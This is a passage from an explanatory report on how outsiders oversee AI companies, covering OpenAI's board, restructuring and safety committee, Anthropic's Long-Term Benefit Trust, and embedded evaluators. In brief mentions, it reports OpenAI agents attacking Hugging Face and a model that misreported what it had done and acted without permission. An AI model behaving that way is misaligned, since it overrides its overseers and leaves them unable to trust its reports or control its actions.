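Neither the election study nor the AI Safety Fund can show whether company money biases research in general. The best-known evidence in AI is about how common such money is. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021), examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 33 who had written about AI ethics and whose funding was traceable, 19 (58%) had received money from a large technology company. If past employment also counts, 32 had a financial tie to one.

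The Abdallas compare this with the tobacco industry, which paid for research to create doubt about the harms of smoking. Their figures do not establish that technology companies have had the same effect, because the study did not test whether professors with company money reached friendlier conclusions. Professors who work on ethics were not unusual in having company money, since 52% of all the computer science professors whose funding the Abdallas could trace had it too. The sample is small, and many professors do not disclose who funds them. The figures do show that a university or a government would struggle to find an expert panel in this field with no ties to the companies.

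Medicine has much better evidence, because researchers can compare hundreds of company-funded trials with trials that companies did not fund. Lundh and colleagues (2017) did this in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 earlier papers on drug and medical device studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
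|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The last row suggests that some of the bias comes from how authors describe their results. Clegg's summary of the election study similarly went further than the academics wanted.

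Sponsored studies were not noticeably worse by the usual measures of quality, such as whether they assigned patients to treatments at random. The difference may come from decisions those measures miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one or not publishing a disappointing trial. An otherwise sound experiment can mislead in the same way if its comparison group is unrepresentative, which Bagchi and colleagues argued was true of the feed experiment.

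Some of the gap may also arise because companies pay mainly for trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, and the review cannot separate this from bias. Its figures do not carry over directly to AI, where a funder may want to find dangers so it can fix them before a release. But they are a good reason not to rely on honest researchers and careful methods alone.

### The Health Effects Institute

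The Health Effects Institute, a US nonprofit that studies air pollution, has tried since 1980 to keep its funders from influencing its findings. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle emissions, and vehicle and engine makers have traditionally each paid about half of its core budget. The two sides often want opposite answers, because a finding that exhaust is more harmful than people thought can lead to stricter rules and higher costs for the companies, while a finding that it is less harmful can undermine the EPA's existing rules.

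The institute separates the money from the results in several steps:

1. Its directors have no ties to the sponsors.
2. A research committee of independent scientists chooses the studies and supervises them. Sponsors can suggest topics but do not pick the researchers.
3. A different committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising a study, reviews the results.
4. The institute publishes the results whichever sponsor they suit, together with the second committee's comments.
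5. It does not recommend policies, so neither side can accuse it of campaigning.

The second committee deals with the problem that people who have chosen a project want it to succeed. The Alignment Project tries to address the same problem by separating its helpers from its judges before the grant, while the institute also has fresh reviewers afterwards.

The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. A Harvard study of six US cities had found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set strict new limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Both sides accepted the institute as a referee. It chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski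 of the University of Ottawa, and the team got full access to the data. Its reanalysis, published in 2000, put the difference at 28%, close to the original 26%.

The institute published this result even though it was unwelcome to many of the companies that would face stricter rules. It has also published results more welcome to those companies. In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University discovered that a setting in standard statistical software had inflated their estimates of how much daily pollution raises death rates. The institute organised a review of the revised analyses, and the main estimate for 90 US cities fell by about a third or more. These are only two episodes from a long history, but both involved findings that one of the sponsors had reason to dislike.

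The AI Safety Fund could copy the two committees fairly easily. Copying the balance between the sponsors would be harder, because the fund's donors are companies and philanthropists, with no regulator among them. The Alignment Project includes governments, but the UK AI Security Institute cannot regulate the companies that contribute.

Access to data is another obstacle. Much of the evidence on air pollution comes from public monitors and health records, which a vehicle maker cannot withhold, whereas an AI company controls access to its unreleased models and internal records. The vehicle makers also had a legal reason to cooperate. The Clean Air Act bars them from using emission controls that create an unreasonable risk to health, so they needed research that a regulator would believe. Unless a law gives an AI company a similar need, it can stop sending money and data to a joint institute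 whose questions it dislikes.

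## OpenAI's nonprofit board

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the people who ran the company, a power that none of the outsiders in the earlier cases had. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. Their successors still control the company, and a committee of the board now has written authority to stop a release.

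### A company controlled by a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It relied on donors such as Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Donations could not pay for the computing power that large models need, and a nonprofit cannot sell shares. So in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money.

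OpenAI capped what those investors could earn. Someone who put $10 million into the first round could get back at most 100 times that, or $1 billion, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the directors owed their duty to the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

Investors couldn't vote for directors. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no board seat. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. When a director left, the others chose the replacement.

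This freed the board from shareholders but left it accountable to almost nobody. The main exception was the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

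### Five days in November 2023

Three directors had left earlier in 2023 without being replaced, so six remained. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. The board needed only a majority to dismiss the chief executive, so Sutskever and the three outside directors had enough votes.

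They announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but gave no examples. Events then moved quickly:

- On 17 November, the board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigned from OpenAI. Microsoft had learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.
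- On 19 November, talks about Altman's return failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft.
- On 20 November, employees threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. Sutskever was among them and said that he regretted his part in the dismissal.
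- On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined them.

The directors gave a fuller explanation of the dismissal too late to affect the outcome. In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its release, had concealed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that before the dismissal he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

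The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

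It is easy to read too much into that last finding. If the directors thought that Altman was misinforming them, they had reason to doubt their ability to oversee safety, even if no product worried them. OpenAI never published the full report, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary came out, with three new directors whom NTD lists as Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

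### Did the structure fail, or did the directors?

The board controlled OpenAI as a legal entity, but much of the company's value lay in employees who were free to leave. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, supplied its computing power and was offering its employees jobs. Employees also had money at stake in an upcoming sale of some of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

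The employees' letter complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A director with no duty to investors could defend that position in law. But almost all the staff threatened to leave. If they had moved to Microsoft, the same research would have continued under a board that answers to shareholders, and OpenAI's directors would have kept control of a nearly empty company but lost their influence over the work they were supposed to oversee.

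The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale criticised them for acting in a hurry, without warning important partners, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had no permanent successor ready. Toner says the directors kept their plan secret because Altman would have done everything possible to undermine the board if he had found out. That explains why they gave no warning, but not why they stayed silent afterwards, when Altman already knew and employees were asking what he had done.

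Whether the structure or the directors are more to blame depends on how the staff would have responded to a better explanation. Sutskever wrote the memo, and he testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati, yet both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Since two of the people who knew the evidence best still signed, publishing it would probably not have stopped most of the others from signing. But OpenAI was close to collapse by then, and Sutskever and Murati may have signed to save it. If the directors had prepared better, they might have prevented that crisis.

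Altman's dismissal remains the clearest case of people with a public-interest mandate using real power over a frontier company against its leader's wishes. It also led to an attempt to remove that power. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that his dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure.

### The Safety and Security Committee

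OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after both leaders of its team for controlling future AI systems resigned. Altman was an original member but left that September, when OpenAI turned the committee into a board oversight committee with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

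The committee oversees safety and security across the development and release of models. Under the agreement that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) in October 2025, the committee can require extra precautions, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The agreement also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, in line with earlier practice.

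A committee can block one model more easily than a board can dismiss a chief executive. When a committee blocks a model, the staff lose some time but keep their leader and their shares, so they have much less reason to leave. The power to block a model may therefore be more useful than the power to dismiss the chief executive, which the board used in 2023.

However, the agreement mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal use. "Mitigation measures" might cover both, but the committee would have to argue for that reading. The gap matters because OpenAI's agents did their worst known damage in 2026 before release or in internal use, including the attack on Hugging Face.

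### The restructuring of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel review. After pressure from both, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October that year.

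The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Investors' profits are no longer capped. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received everything above the cap if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable. It now gets its 26% share of any increase in OpenAI's value, plus a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The new terms leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and probably worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy. The nonprofit's wealth also now depends on the share price of the company it oversees.

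The Foundation's control doesn't depend on the 26%. It comes from a special class of shares, called Class N, which only the Foundation holds. The attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring on conditions that included these:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company cannot change its mission or sell itself without the Foundation's written approval.
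- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. Its chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors receive.
- The company gives the Foundation the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
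- The company publishes a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

The rule on safety goes well beyond the balancing of interests that the law requires of other public benefit corporations. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise opposition to the restructuring, called this rule and the committee's powers its two "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

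But the rule depends on how directors interpret it. They must first agree that a decision concerns safety. The mission is also broad enough to support opposite conclusions, since a director could argue that humanity benefits from getting a useful model sooner. California tries to address this through yearly training on directors' duties for those who serve on both boards, provided by the company's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

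The nonprofit lost some influence over Microsoft. Previously, it was up to the nonprofit's board to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft's licence did not cover technology from that point on. Under the 2025 deal, Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any system that an independent panel has verified as AGI (Fortune, 2025).

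The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence of it "ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The old board was surely trying to do that when it dismissed Altman. Weissman is right that the attempt didn't last, and the restructuring gives the Foundation's directors a further reason not to try again, because most of them also run the company.

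### Nine directors on both boards

In the first half of 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, were also on the company's board, and Kolter was the only one who was not. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance".

In July the Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, would join both its board and the company's. Quartz (2026) linked their appointment to a possible sale of shares to the public. Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee on 9 September, but he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Unless somebody has left, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors therefore serve on both boards.

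The Foundation can replace the company's directors, but nine members of the Foundation's board are company directors themselves. If the board decides by simple majority, it needs six votes, so Kolter and Christiano, the other two members, would have to persuade at least four of those nine. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 did not sit on a second OpenAI board.

Christiano's appointment is still the strongest sign that the Foundation wants some independent judgment. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's centre for AI standards. The OpenAI Foundation says he will not take part in the centre's work on OpenAI or in its model evaluations.

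In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that OpenAI was not looking for a director who would reassure the public. But he has only one vote on a board that picks its own members, and he asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

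Christiano's arrival may also have satisfied one of the states' conditions. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, which Kolter and Christiano do. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" means anyone who is a director when the deadline arrives. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, he doesn't count, and one of the nine would have had to give up a seat by late October 2026.

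### Has the committee ever stopped a release?

OpenAI slowed or cancelled two releases in 2026, but nobody has shown that the committee ordered it to. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

The first delay came that summer, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

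On 3 September, after strengthening its protections, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was its first model at the critical level, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, reports that the committee has the final say on releases, so it presumably approved this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by then.

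On 28 September OpenAI scrapped its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more capable than the previous one but more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model wasn't reliable enough to release.

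The decision was costly and, as far as outsiders can tell, came from the staff. The committee may still have influenced it, because managers who know that a committee can reject a model may withdraw a bad one first, and outsiders would not see that the veto had had any effect. But the company had other reasons to be careful that month, since Altman had just promised to admit embedded evaluators, and politicians were discussing urgent regulation. If the committee published its decisions, even in one sentence per model, outsiders could tell whether it restrains the company or approves whatever reaches it.

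### The six questions, then and now

| | November 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the outsiders? | The nonprofit's existing directors | The Foundation's existing directors, who also appoint the company's |
| Who pays? | The nonprofit; its outside directors held no shares in the business | The Foundation, whose wealth depends on the company's share price |
| What may they see? | Anything in law, but in practice they relied on Altman and his staff | Nine directors see the company's board papers; Kolter has a written right to the same information |
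| What may they publish? | Whatever the board chose to announce | The same; the company must also report yearly on its mission, but the committee need not publish its decisions |
| What may they decide? | Everything, including who runs the company | Who directs the company, and whether it may release a model |
| Who can end the arrangement? | The directors, though staff and Microsoft forced most of them out | The Foundation's board can give up its special shares; the California agreement ends only if both sides consent |

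Google could dissolve its advisory council in nine days, but OpenAI can't withdraw from its agreement with California on its own. OpenAI must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its special shares. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the plan at the Foundation's expense, but can't veto it and would have to persuade a court to block it. Reducing the committee's powers also requires advance notice, but with no minimum period.

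The nonprofit board also has better formal access to information. Toner complained that the old board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board, which should prevent a repeat, though he won't learn there about problems that managers keep from both boards.

### Who can enforce the mission?

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

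The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted it and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view. The jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, as Fortune (2026) notes, so the verdict is not evidence for or against the restructuring. Musk promised to appeal.

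Even a donor who had given the organisation $38 million and had almost unlimited money for lawyers failed to get a ruling on the mission. Unless his appeal succeeds, enforcement rests mainly with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Voters elect both, so the public has more say over them than over any trustee or evaluator. But they also have local interests to consider. California's agreement opens with OpenAI's contribution to jobs and tax revenue in the state, and its first condition is that the Foundation and the company keep their headquarters there.

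## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2020, gave the power to elect four of the company's seven directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no part of Anthropic. At OpenAI, by contrast, most of the people who can replace the company's directors are company directors themselves. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust kept its power to elect four directors, but the founders gained a majority of the votes on most other matters.

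### How the trust works

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) begins with the problem that a company can harm people who have no dealings with it and so can't bargain with it. Directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh those people's interests, but they answer only to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created the Trust as a shareholder with no financial interest in the company's profits.

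The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The shares pay nothing and carry no vote on ordinary shareholder business. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes a board of five on which the trustees would elect one director, then two, then three. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years, and it later enlarged the board to seven.

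These directors have the same duties as the others, including the duty to weigh Anthropic's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. They don't take orders from the trustees, who have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Trustees who think a director is neglecting safety can argue with that director or elect someone else.

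Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a pseudonymous writer who studied the company's pre-listing charter, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the shares. The warning gives trustees time to press the directors to intervene. The trustees probably have to work through the directors to block a decision about a model, although Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal wrote that the trust can block important decisions, in an article that Bilanz published in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

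The trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. These are the parties whose interests the trust is supposed to balance against everyone else's.

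### The trustees and their directors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors by majority vote. Terms last one year, and the trustees can renew them without limit. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee.

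Nasdaq, the exchange that lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a "controlled company" under the trust's power over the board. This exemption lets an executive sit on the committee that has a right to advance notice of new trustees. The committee cannot veto them, but the notice gives Anthropic a chance to object before the trustees vote.

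Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one vacancy at the end of October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in June 2026
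- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security and joined in October.

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer listed as a trustee in October.

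In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now formed a majority. The other three appointees were Jay Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft who worked in the first Trump White House.

The trust's board majority lasted only weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when loops published. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders, and the charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trustees could have restored their majority but did not. They may have struggled to find a suitable person, but they probably did not consider the majority urgent.

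### How shareholders can overrule the trustees

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted to be able to correct it. It expected most changes to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But "failsafe" provisions let shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains directors, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections by then and to have more at stake.

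*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that if shareholders can rewrite the trust, it may work only while they like what it does, and that Anthropic had not shown publicly that the trust could do anything they disliked. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the supermajority needed to change the trust and on who holds the shares. The trust would be little more than an adviser if a few large investors could reach the threshold, but very hard to remove if almost every shareholder had to agree.

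Anthropic's 2023 account gave no figures, and the charter that loops read did not contain the failsafe. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders, so loops concluded that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Francis still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October, four days before Anthropic published its plans for the share offering.

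In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the offering documents that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

One argument for this arrangement is that trustees who choose their own successors could make a serious mistake, and somebody has to be able to correct it. OpenAI's staff had no formal power to remove directors, but they forced out most of those who had dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's rules at least provide a procedure. But employees often own shares, and a delayed model could cost them money. The trust is weakest when the founders and staff have persuaded themselves that a dangerous release is safe.

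### What the share offering disclosed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, describes five classes of stock. Zinner gives the number of directors from the final version.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
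| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

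The founders' voting majority comes from a single Class F share, and selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it. An investor who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the votes, against the founders' 50.1%. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The share lapses once there have been fewer than three of the seven founders at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

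The trustees' majority on the board may be less secure than it looks. According to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus, one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval comes from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats on their own.

Anthropic warned investors that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that comes to a vote. In a draft of the filing, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic disclosed that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of the shares. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprints the Reuters report.

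### What the listing changed

Outside investors lost the most. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust had four seats. The investors' seat, which Anthropic created in 2023 to make sure the board would hear their views "into the future", lasted about three years. A general shareholder vote now fills all three seats outside the trust's control, so the founders can choose those directors whatever other shareholders want. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control.

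The trust kept the same number of seats, but the founders now form a majority of shareholders, so a group that disagrees with the trustees no longer has to assemble one. In the filing, Anthropic justifies this by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, but the trust is meant as a safeguard in case the people in charge weigh the public's interests badly, and it is a poor one if it depends on their good judgment.

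The founders' financial interest is harder to assess. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, which reduces what they gain from a higher share price. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares. At the offer price of $83, the 20% each founder would keep would still be worth about $4 billion.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Public investors have too few votes to apply that pressure directly, so it is more likely to come through the share price, which affects how much Anthropic can raise by selling more stock and how well it can pay its staff.

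### If trustees and investors disagreed about a release

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can block a decision when commercial pressure conflicts with safety. Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The trustees think the test results show an unacceptable danger, but Amazon, Google and several large funds want the model released because a rival has just launched something similar. The rules suggest how this dispute would go.

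1. The trustees can advise the board and the executives to wait, but can't order them to. Neither of the known examples of steps that require advance notice is an ordinary release, so the trustees may have to find out about it from the directors.
2. The executives would probably decide unless the board took the matter up. If it did, and every seat was full, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. If one of the four favoured release, the vote could go 4 to 3 the other way. With one trust seat empty, it could be 3 to 3, and under the charter that applied in October, Dario Amodei would decide.
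3. The trustees could remove a director who voted for release and elect a replacement. They would have to act before the launch, and the new director would still have to use independent judgment.
4. If the board delayed the model, the investors could not vote the trust's directors out. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no general vote. Shareholders with a large enough stake could sue over the way the directors had balanced their duties, but Delaware law gives such directors wide protection.
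5. The investors would therefore turn to the founders. If the founders agreed with them, they could seek the employees' support and overrule the trust. If the founders agreed with the trustees, the investors could do little except complain or sell.

Some investors also have influence that doesn't depend on votes. Google supplies Anthropic with computing and has agreed to provide financing on certain conditions. Chip companies that bought shares in the private sale alongside the offering have similar contracts. Zinner points out that these contracts give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Even without such pressure, Anthropic might avoid upsetting these suppliers because it needs enormous amounts of computing.

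The trust therefore protects Anthropic well against investors who want to release a model too early, but much less against its own founders. An outsider might expect almost the reverse from an independent body, though this arrangement may suit a company whose leaders worry more about AI than its investors do.

### Has the trust changed any decision?

The trust's visible actions are its appointments of directors and trustees. Anthropic's announcements and the coverage of its share offering do not report that the trust has delayed a model, changed a safety policy or stopped a deal.

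Anthropic has made some cautious choices that cost it sales. It gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking. It also chose not to build image and video generators, and said in the filing that this would save computing power for its research and safety priorities. Anthropic presents both choices as its own, along with its agreement to let METR's evaluators work inside the company, and the founders might well have made all three without the Trust.

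The lack of public conflict is consistent with the trust having influence, because the trustees' power to remove directors could affect decisions without the public knowing, just as the veto held by OpenAI's safety committee could. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business, so years without a public conflict would be normal even if the trust worked perfectly.

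The trustees' public silence is equally consistent with the trust having no power. The public record would look the same if the trustees had never looked closely at a model, or if they had objected, lost and kept quiet. They may also agree with the founders about most things, since a board that included the founders chose the first trustees. Outsiders could learn more if the trustees published a short yearly account of the decisions on which the board consulted them, or if a trustee resigned and explained why.

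The trust's appointments are some evidence of its priorities. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's filing lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are supposed to have expertise, but none of the four current trustees is known mainly for work on it. The directors they and their predecessors chose are mostly senior business executives. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, while a professor of machine learning chairs OpenAI's.

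Experienced executives may be better than researchers at getting straight answers from managers. Narasimhan has run a company that must prove its products safe before it can sell them, so his experience is more relevant to decisions about releasing a dangerous model than that of most executives. But directors without technical training depend more on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results, so they need outside experts who can check what the staff tell them.

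Loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which might restrict whom the trust can appoint. Anthropic says it keeps the arrangement adjustable to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", which explains why it allows amendments but not why it keeps the terms secret.

The trust could become much more powerful when the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once their special share lapses. The board would then split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms, which would make a hostile takeover harder. But all seven founders are still at Anthropic more than five years after they started it, and they could easily remain in charge throughout the period that Amodei considers the riskiest.

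## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors and OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but most members of these bodies can't test a model themselves, whereas outside evaluators can. METR, the nonprofit that Dario Amodei named in his September essay, has tested leading models since 2023, and several other groups do similar work. These evaluators usually worked outside the companies and saw a model shortly before its release until 2026, when some of them moved into the companies' offices.

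### What tests of finished models missed

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. On two of those days, Apollo could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

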